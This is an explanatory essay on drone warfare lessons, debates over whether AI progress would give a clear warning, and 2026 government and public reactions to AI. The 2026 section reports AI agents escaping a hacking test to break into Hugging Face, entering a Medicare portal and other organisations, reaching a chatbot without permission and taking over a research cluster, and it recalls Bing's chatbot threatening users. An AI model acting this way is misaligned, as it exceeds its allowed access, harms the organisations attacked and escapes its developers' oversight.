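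The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh only partly previewed the war in Ukraine. The TB2 is a small, reusable aircraft that fires missiles, and drones of its class can cost millions of dollars. The typical weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small explosive drone that a pilot steers into a target using live video. According to *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025), Russian drones costing around $400 each have destroyed American-made Abrams tanks worth $8 million or more. An army that had learned from 2020 to shoot down TB2s would still have been unprepared for thousands of FPVs.

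Ukraine adapted very fast after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* counts seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026. Over the same period, annual production capacity rose from about 5,000 drones to a projected 7 million. Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. In 2024 it set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the world's first according to Pusztaszeri and Harding in *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*.

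Estimates of what caused casualties changed just as quickly. In 2023 some observers thought artillery caused 80 to 90 per cent of Ukrainian casualties. By January 2026 Carnegie Endowment (2026) was linking about 70 per cent of all casualties in the war to drones, and later that year Kyiv Independent put the share for small drones alone at around 80 per cent. These figures are rough, and some casualties involve both weapons because drones also find targets for artillery. Even so, measurement error does not easily explain so large a change.

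### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, thinks these weapons have changed warfare and that the United States has been slow to respond. He uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, March 2026) applies the idea to the new war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Iran's Shahed-136 is a one-way drone that has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres and costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Horowitz and Kahn accept that defenders can often shoot down as many as 80 per cent of such drones, but their argument is about cost and supply. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so an army that fires one at a $35,000 drone spends more than a hundred times what the attacker did. If Iran sends a hundred drones at that price, it spends $3.5 million, while stopping eighty of them with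 one Patriot each costs the defender $320 million and the other twenty still get through.

The comparison leaves out the value of the drone's target, which may be worth far more than the interceptor. But an army can still run out of interceptors. The manufacturer made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while the United Arab Emirates reported attacks by 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles in the first days of the war. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* cites a later Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Some of those were used against ballistic missiles, so the estimate supports Horowitz and Kahn's concern about stocks but does not isolate the effect of drones.

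Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. It criticises remarks by Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, that dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations, and finds the same attitude in parts of Western armed forces and industry.

### Biddle's case for evolution

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that the often new tools used in Ukraine had mostly produced familiar results. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their tanks in eighteen months, which many people took as a sign that the tank was obsolete. Few people had drawn that conclusion when Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, or when Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in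 1943 (the losses included replacement tanks).

Biddle also calculated how many casualties artillery caused per hundred rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second. For Ukraine, he assumed that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, used the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of those casualties, and got about eight. He saw this as steady growth of around 0.05 a year since 1914, with no sudden jump. But the figure for Ukraine is more than two and a half times that for the Second World War, so the growth was less steady than he suggested. The Ukraine estimate also relies on a casualty count from one of the two sides.

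His explanation is that armies adapt. The Russians learned to jam the satellite signals that guided Ukraine's American rockets. Above all, soldiers on both sides spread out, took cover and hid, so new weapons killed far fewer of them than tests would suggest.

The calculation is out of date as a guide to drones because it measures artillery, and drones have since become the main cause of death. The argument about adaptation has held up better, because Russian advances had largely stalled in 2026 and a front that barely moves despite enormous losses still resembles the First World War.

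Others share his caution for different reasons. The air power specialist Justin Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that short-range drones have done so well partly because neither side controls the air and both lost their best armoured units early. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares drones to cavalry, citing a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry. Mandle (2026) treats drones as part of a longer information revolution, and thinks a real break may come only with fully autonomous weapons.

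The Iran war is some evidence against Bronk's argument, because Iran's drones strained American defences even while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran heavily. But these were mostly long-range drones aimed at bases and cities, so an army can learn little from them about whether FPVs would stop an armoured attack that had proper air support.

### One war, two readings

Biddle and his opponents largely agree about what soldiers in Ukraine are doing. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports the Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov's view that commanders can no longer mass troops and equipment within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front, and must scatter and hide them. Pukhov thinks this has overturned a principle that commanders had followed for centuries, while Biddle considers dispersal an old remedy that keeps the effect of new weapons small. Both accept that drones work, so a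 video of one hitting a tank cannot settle their disagreement.

Pukhov and Bronk also disagree about cause and effect. Pukhov says drones have made armoured breakthroughs impossible, while Bronk's argument suggests that drones are so effective because the armies could no longer attempt such breakthroughs. The dates support Bronk's account of how the deadlock began. He puts the end of large-scale manoeuvre at mid-2023, when artillery was still thought to cause most casualties, though drones were already spotting for it. Pukhov may still be right that drones now keep the front from moving.

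Foreign observers of a war see a weapon used under one set of conditions and have to guess how much of the result would apply under their own. Fravel gives a small example from Kosovo in 1999, where NATO's air campaign showed how far stealth and precision had advanced, but also that simple measures such as camouflaging tanks could make them less effective. A government that feared air attack might reasonably have been more interested in the camouflage.

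Decisions are easier when they don't depend on resolving such arguments. In 1991 nearly any reading of the Gulf War implied that China should modernise its military. An army with thousands of tanks now has to decide how much money and training to move from tanks to drones, and the war in Ukraine supports conflicting answers.

### What the United States had changed by late 2026

The US armed forces acted on drones without settling the debate. Russia began firing Shahed drones at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and the US forces copied the Shahed to make their own long-range drone, LUCAS. It joined the forces in the Middle East in December 2025, after taking eighteen months to get through the Pentagon's purchasing system, so just over half of the delay came before the purchasing process began.

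The Pentagon set up the Drone Dominance Program, which holds competitions for small drones and buys from the winners. Brest (2026), in *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, reports that the programme ordered 30,000 drones for about $150 million after the first competition and 60,000 for $300 million after the second. That is $5,000 each, more than ten times the price of the Russian drones, although some of the American models fly much further. The whole programme should buy about 300,000 drones for $1.1 billion, which is as many as Ukraine would make in about sixteen days if it met its 2026 target.

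The small orders are partly deliberate. Travis Metz, who heads the Pentagon office in charge, told Brest that the technology changes so fast that drones kept in warehouses would soon be out of date. Comparing the United States with a country at war is also harsh. But manufacturing was an obstacle too. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that companies were delivering the first orders late for lack of parts. From the second round, the Pentagon also banned Chinese motors and battery packs, although China mass-produces much of the key technology.

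Training was further behind than buying. The Army expected to have enough attack drones for every squad by the end of September 2026, with 10,000 already issued and another 30,000 on the way. Its programme director, Colonel Gregory Merkl, said in MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* that the Army could operate them at platoon level, one step above the squad, but still had to qualify pilots in the squads. Soldiers also needed places at their home bases to practise against jamming.

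The administration's budget request for 2027 included $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Qubit's *A szemünk láttára forgatják fel a drónok a modern hadviselést* (2026). That was 5 per cent of the record $1.5 trillion request, which also included new stealth fighters and bombers. The Pentagon still looked abroad for expertise in some kinds of drone. When it tested reusable bomber drones in Michigan on 13 November 2026, six of the eight suppliers that qualified were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*.

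## Whether AI would give a clear warning, 2015 to 2025

Years of video from Ukraine did not settle what drones meant for warfare. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, predicted an even less conclusive argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do roughly anything a human mind can. He wrote that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He expected signs of its approach, but thought people would dispute every one, so anyone who acted on a sign would risk looking foolish.

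### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky started from a well-known psychology experiment. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the researchers watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke filled the room. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

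| People in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of students |
| Three students | 38% of the eight groups |
| One student and two actors | 10% of students |

The gap between 75 and 38 per cent understates the effect, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each student had behaved as the solitary ones did, the chance of at least one report would have been

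1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Only three of the 24 students in these groups ever reported the smoke, and only one did so in the first four minutes, according to a passage from the paper that a reader quoted in the online discussion of *Beyond fire alarms*.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays outwardly calm while checking the others, sees calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people find it easier to act on.

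The effect is better supported than this explanation. In another experiment by the same psychologists, students heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. A Macmillan textbook reports that 85 per cent of those who thought they were alone tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. The listeners couldn't see one another, so fear of looking silly can hardly be the whole reason.

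Later research on real emergencies is more encouraging. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video footage from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in public fights and that someone is more likely to help in a crowded place. But a fight is much easier to recognise than thin smoke. If groups fail to act because the signs are ambiguous, the smoke experiment is still relevant to AI, where Yudkowsky expected ambiguous signs.

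### "Fifty years away"

Yudkowsky also argued that even the people working on a breakthrough can't tell how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran the first one in December 1942. Outsiders with average knowledge should expect to predict a breakthrough's timing less well than Fermi and the Wrights did, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

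Fermi is a weaker example than he seems. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, said he meant ten per cent. He changed his mind after experiments showed that fission releases neutrons. This was more than three and a half years before his reactor worked. Wilbur Wright made his remark after a discouraging summer of glider trials, and it may have been as much a complaint as a forecast.

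A forecast of "fifty years" isn't necessarily a mistake either. If a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.02, or fifty years, and it is still fifty years just before the breakthrough happens. A forecaster could correctly repeat that answer every year and still give no warning. This is probably a better argument than the anecdotes for Yudkowsky's practical point that a long forecast is no reason to put off preparing.

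He doubted that AI experts were really forecasting at all. At a conference he asked a panel, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent, and within months one had reached about 70. The second forecast held narrowly, as programs reached 90 per cent in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

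### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agrees that people hide their fear in company, but doubts that fire alarms stop them doing so. She describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms get people out of buildings because they wake sleepers, make an unbearable noise, and give cautious people a reason they can cite for leaving. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority will also be angry with anyone who stays.

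In her account, concern grows gradually when there is no alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees that it is odd, and a third goes to look. She thinks public concern about the ozone layer grew in much this way. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible, but it followed years of work by a few worried scientists. Biologists' concern about moving genes between organisms also spread from a handful of people, and some of their colleagues opposed them until the end.

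Hiroshima is the closest thing to a natural alarm that Grace can think of, though she notes that Japan had not surrendered when the second bomb fell three days later. That is a harsh test, since the Japanese government had confirmed that the first bomb was atomic only the evening before the second fell.

Grace does not think alarms matter much. She would rather people asked whether embarrassment is keeping them too calm, and made it easier for others to voice a worry. But she suggests that anyone who does think alarms are important should build some. They should choose a measurable result before reacting to it could embarrass anyone, and get people with authority to agree on what they will do if AI reaches it. This kind of alarm requires only a few institutions to keep a promise, whereas the kind Yudkowsky was looking for requires a whole society to agree.

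A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that natural alarms may well be rare, but that this is the problem. The reader asked why the world responded so badly to Covid-19 if people coordinate so well without such alarms. Grace had already partly conceded this point, saying that the usual process of gradually rising concern did not look obviously good enough for AI. She and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether to expect anything from that process.

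### The chance of a jump

A sudden jump in AI's ability would be the hardest sign to explain away, though it might come too late to be useful. AI Impacts had collected its examples of historical jumps with this possibility in mind. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) concluded there was no compelling reason to think AI more likely to jump than other technologies, which it thought did so extremely rarely. It called the question open and said many thinkers disagreed.

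The best-known argument for a jump is that AI could help to improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast or far enough to dominate. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple insight, so AI would jump ahead once somebody found it. AI Impacts replied that people have discovered many simple things, and jumps are still rare. A third argument is that software is easy to copy, so a single human-level system could soon become millions. But each copy would normally replace a slightly worse program that was already running, so copying can make a jump larger but can hardly create one.

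The answer about copying is the most convincing of the three. The answer about feedback relies on how such loops usually turn out, and an AI that improves AI might be an unusual case. AI Impacts did say it would take the argument seriously if someone gave strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop.

The historical rate is also less reassuring than it sounds. Grace found about one large, robust jump for every thousand years of data on a trend, which gives any single measure a 1 per cent chance of one in a decade. But AI researchers follow many measures. If there were fifty and they were independent, the chance that at least one jumped within ten years would be

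1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Measures of AI are not independent, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that a jump in any particular measure that mattered would be surprising, even though a jump somewhere in AI would not be.

Grace's group studied only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial jump in either. Even AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, was just a few years ahead of the earlier trend. Across all the technologies studied, 15 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and 14 of those changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would also be a warning of faster progress afterwards.

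### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

Of the three AI events that most shook governments or markets before 2026, AlphaGo's victory came closest to being a real jump. In 2013 the best programs for the board game Go could beat a professional only with a head start of about four stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo, made by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, privately beat the European champion 5–0 without a head start. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away.

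South Korea's government announced a trillion won (about $860 million) for AI two days after the last game. Officials can hardly have designed the programme in two days, so they had presumably been preparing something already.

China's national AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030, is dated 8 July 2017, 480 days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and six weeks after it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The comparison is reasonable as a description of public interest, but it fits the policy less well, because six weeks is too short to write a national plan and China had already published a three-year AI programme in May 2016. AlphaGo probably made an existing policy more urgent and more ambitious.

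Both governments treated AI as a source of wealth and national strength. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether AlphaGo meant that AGI was close. He took it more seriously than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because AlphaGo used fairly general learning methods. But he pointed out that anyone could reply that Go was just easier than people had thought. People had said the same about chess, and nothing in the match could rule it out for Go.

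### ChatGPT and the governments of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. The main novelty was a free website where anyone could hold a conversation with the model. Very little of the model's ability was new. OpenAI had given selected developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in June 2020, and opened it to almost any developer in November 2021. It built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a later version that had finished training in early 2022 and that developers could already use in other forms. In January 2022, OpenAI had also described its method of using human feedback to make models follow instructions.

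People who followed the field did not need the website to see a warning. In September 2021, Grace was recommending GPT-3 as evidence that a worried person could point to, nearly fifteen months before most of the public had used anything like it.

| Response | Date | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| China publishes draft rules for generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| Britain announces a £100 million taskforce | 24 April 2023 | 145 |
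| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| Britain opens an international summit at Bletchley Park | 1 November 2023 | 336 |

These lags are close to those after Sputnik, when the United States created ARPA in 126 days and passed the law creating NASA in 298. If the count starts in June 2020 instead, the British taskforce took two years and ten months. The capability, like the Soviet rocket, was public knowledge for some time before most politicians paid attention to it.

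ChatGPT was one of several causes. On 14 March 2023, 41 days before Britain announced its taskforce, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly more capable. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That month the heads of the leading AI companies also signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The dates can't separate the effects of a popular website, a better model and famous people speaking out. Grace had expected the last of these to matter, suggesting in 2021 that Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI were more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

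At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw ChatGPT as having some characteristics of an alarm, since it raised public awareness and drew more attention to AI safety. ChatGPT did not produce agreement that AGI was near. But by the end of 2023 a head of government could express worry about advanced AI in public without much embarrassment, which Yudkowsky had not expected until very late.

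### DeepSeek and the stock market

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 per cent. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. President Trump called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

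R1 roughly matched o1, an OpenAI model available in an early version since September 2024, so it did not extend what AI could do. People were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up within months, despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy, and was giving the model away.

Some of this news was public before the sell-off. On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek had published V3, the model underneath R1, and reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors who thought cheap training would hurt Nvidia could have sold then. They sold 32 days later, on 27 January 2025, just as DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, argued that V3 was the real innovation and that its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. He had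 a commercial reason to play DeepSeek down, but V3's release a month before the sell-off supports his first point.

Investors reacted to DeepSeek in January faster than any government had reacted to ChatGPT, but they probably understood no more than governments had. Shares fell because investors feared that companies would need far fewer chips. Companies kept buying more, and over several months investors changed their minds about what DeepSeek meant. By July, Nvidia was the first company in the world worth $4 trillion.

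### What was left of the argument by the end of 2025

Yudkowsky was wrong, or at least much too pessimistic, about what people would feel able to do before AGI arrived. He can answer that he allowed for some change, since he wrote that signs might become so blatant very shortly before the end that serious people would start to say AGI was ten years off. That answer works only if the end is very near, which nobody in 2025 could know.

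His claim that no sign would settle the matter held up well. In 2017 he imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots soon made that objection hard to maintain, but people who had seen the same models continued to disagree. In April 2025 a group of forecasters that included a former OpenAI researcher published a scenario with superhuman AI in about 2027. That same month two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI was a "normal technology" that would take decades to transform the economy.

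Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in the autumn of 2023. The researchers' forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent both times. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed their view of when AGI might come much more than their view of how dangerous it would be. Neither release came close to meeting the definition of an alarm in *AI fire alarm scenarios*, which is roughly something that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI safety.

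Some of the action governments took in 2023 did not last. Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. In February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Other governments went further than before. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August, and California passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models in September.

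*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. This applies even to misbehaviour by an AI, which might seem a clearer warning than another gain in ability. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users and urged a journalist to leave his wife. Some researchers found this alarming, while Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the early assumption of no such warning before a catastrophe now looks weaker. It adds that preparing for warnings, especially ambiguous ones, could be valuable, but that almost nobody is doing so.

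Alarms with a trigger chosen in advance, as Grace described, had some success. From 2023 several AI companies published rules that tied stronger precautions to particular abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied one of these rules to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It acted without having shown that the model could do this, and without needing anyone else to agree. But Anthropic had written the rule itself and also judged when it applied.

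## How governments and publics responded to AI in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, the company gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. That week the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that grew out of the taskforce of 2023, published the results of its own tests of the model about a week after the announcement.

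These officials grasped the danger within days because the developer told them about it and they already knew that weak software was a problem. Few other people could try Mythos, so it did little to demonstrate the danger to anyone else. Unplanned demonstrations came from July onwards.

### How long the incidents stayed unknown

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task on its own by using other software. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, but they left the test and attacked a real company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026). Reuters reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first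 what had happened (*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

Other cases came to light over the following weeks. The table shows how long the developer, outsiders and governments took to learn of each incident. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Axios. Anadolu Agency is the source for the Anthropic disclosure.

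| Incident | Developer learns | Outsiders learn | Government acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | 30 July, three to four months after the first tests involved | Federal Trade Commission confirms an industry-wide inquiry, 30 September |
| An OpenAI agent enters a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September (84 days) | Could not act before 10 September |
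| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days after the attack ended) | Hugging Face announces a break-in, 16 July (3 days); OpenAI's full report, 26 August (44 days) | Senate inquiry, by 11 September (60 days) |
| Unknown attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, late November | No developer identified | 28 November | Prime minister's statement, 30 November (2 days later) |

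The incidents did not necessarily cause the responses listed beside them in the last column. For example, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

In July the victim told the public about the attack four days before the developer realised its own agents were responsible. Unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, the people who built these agents had no head start on outsiders. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out what its agent had done, and the Australian government then waited at least ten more days.

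Delays in reporting incidents seem to have shortened during the year. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, this one in training, reached an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI reported it within five days, according to Press Trust of India. But one quick report doesn't establish a trend, and a list like this can only include incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI down, complained in November that OpenAI had still not given a full account of a swarm of agents taking over one of its research clusters.

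### The United Nations and the channel to China

World leaders met in New York in the week of 21 September for the opening of the UN General Assembly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), by the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, lists the main events. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the Hugging Face attack. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Wednesday Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Delangue and the head of the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face ten weeks earlier both asked governments to cooperate on testing and on disclosing incidents.

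President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. Yet on 25 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping, his government announced a channel for the United States and China to contact each other about AI incidents, along with regular talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

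The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their capitals in 1963, almost eighteen years after Hiroshima. The new channel came 74 days after the Hugging Face attack. Governments in 2026 could copy the earlier line, and a channel costs little and commits neither side to restraint.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord provides for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how the companies' models behave. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord appears to have no legal force. Trump presented it as the industry regulating itself.

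Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far beyond the best human minds, and no such system existed in September 2026. The order therefore made it harder to tell from an official document whether the government meant a customer-service chatbot or a possible threat to human control.

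On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), says the group is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It gives no timetable, but Reuters reported a 120-day deadline for a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. If the count starts on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

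Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a group whose charter covers finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biological threats. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. The group will also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said the group lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public-relations exercise.

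The Force appeared 83 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, sooner than ARPA did after Sputnik. But its task was to write a report, while ARPA had money to spend on research. This makes the Force more like the Briggs committee of 1939, which did not lead to a quick programme, though the Force's members are far more powerful than Briggs was.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly during the year. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, an online survey of 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent said a positive one. The negative share was up from 36 per cent in August and was the highest since the question began in March. The poll's margin of error was 3 points. For a change between two polls of the same size, the margin is larger:

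3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points

The three-point rise behind the headline about a "new high" could therefore be chance.

In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026) to 55 per cent in March 2026 (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). The March figure came from a telephone survey of 1,397 adults. The share was 53 per cent in the poll released on 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

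The 11-point rise between those two earlier polls is much too large to be chance, and it happened before any of the summer's incidents became public. Responses barely changed between March and September, while agents were attacking real organisations and the heads of AI companies were asking to slow down.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. Three weeks earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found 39 per cent calling it bad, but half of its respondents were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the October poll chose a side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls with random samples and also found that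 many people choose a middle answer if there is one, but more were negative than positive in all five.

Some questions do show movement:

| Question | Earlier reading | Latest reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser: more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | About 2 to 1 concerned, November 2021 | 52% to 9%, June |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44%, April 2025; 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September |
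| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August | 39%, September |
| UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026): Trump has handled AI poorly | 50%, March | 57%, September |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH: which party people trust on AI | Roughly even, April | Democrats 26%, Republicans 19%, neither 49%, October |

Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, and the UMass poll had only 1,000 respondents. Still, opinions of the technology had mostly soured by the spring, and the later change was in opinions of the people in charge of it.

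It is harder to tell whether the incidents made people more afraid of losing control of AI, because the polls worded their questions too differently to show a trend. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March, 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, so the fear was already common months before the Hugging Face attack. In September 38 per cent told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. In October 33 per cent told ABC, the Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction.

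Roser takes the Quinnipiac poll to show that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. This slightly overstates the result, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it very unlikely. When the October poll asked about a high risk, the share who agreed was less than half as large.

Poll answers were more consistent on policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent favoured stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent favoured slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll, reported on 8 October in Scripps News' *Most Americans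 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast.

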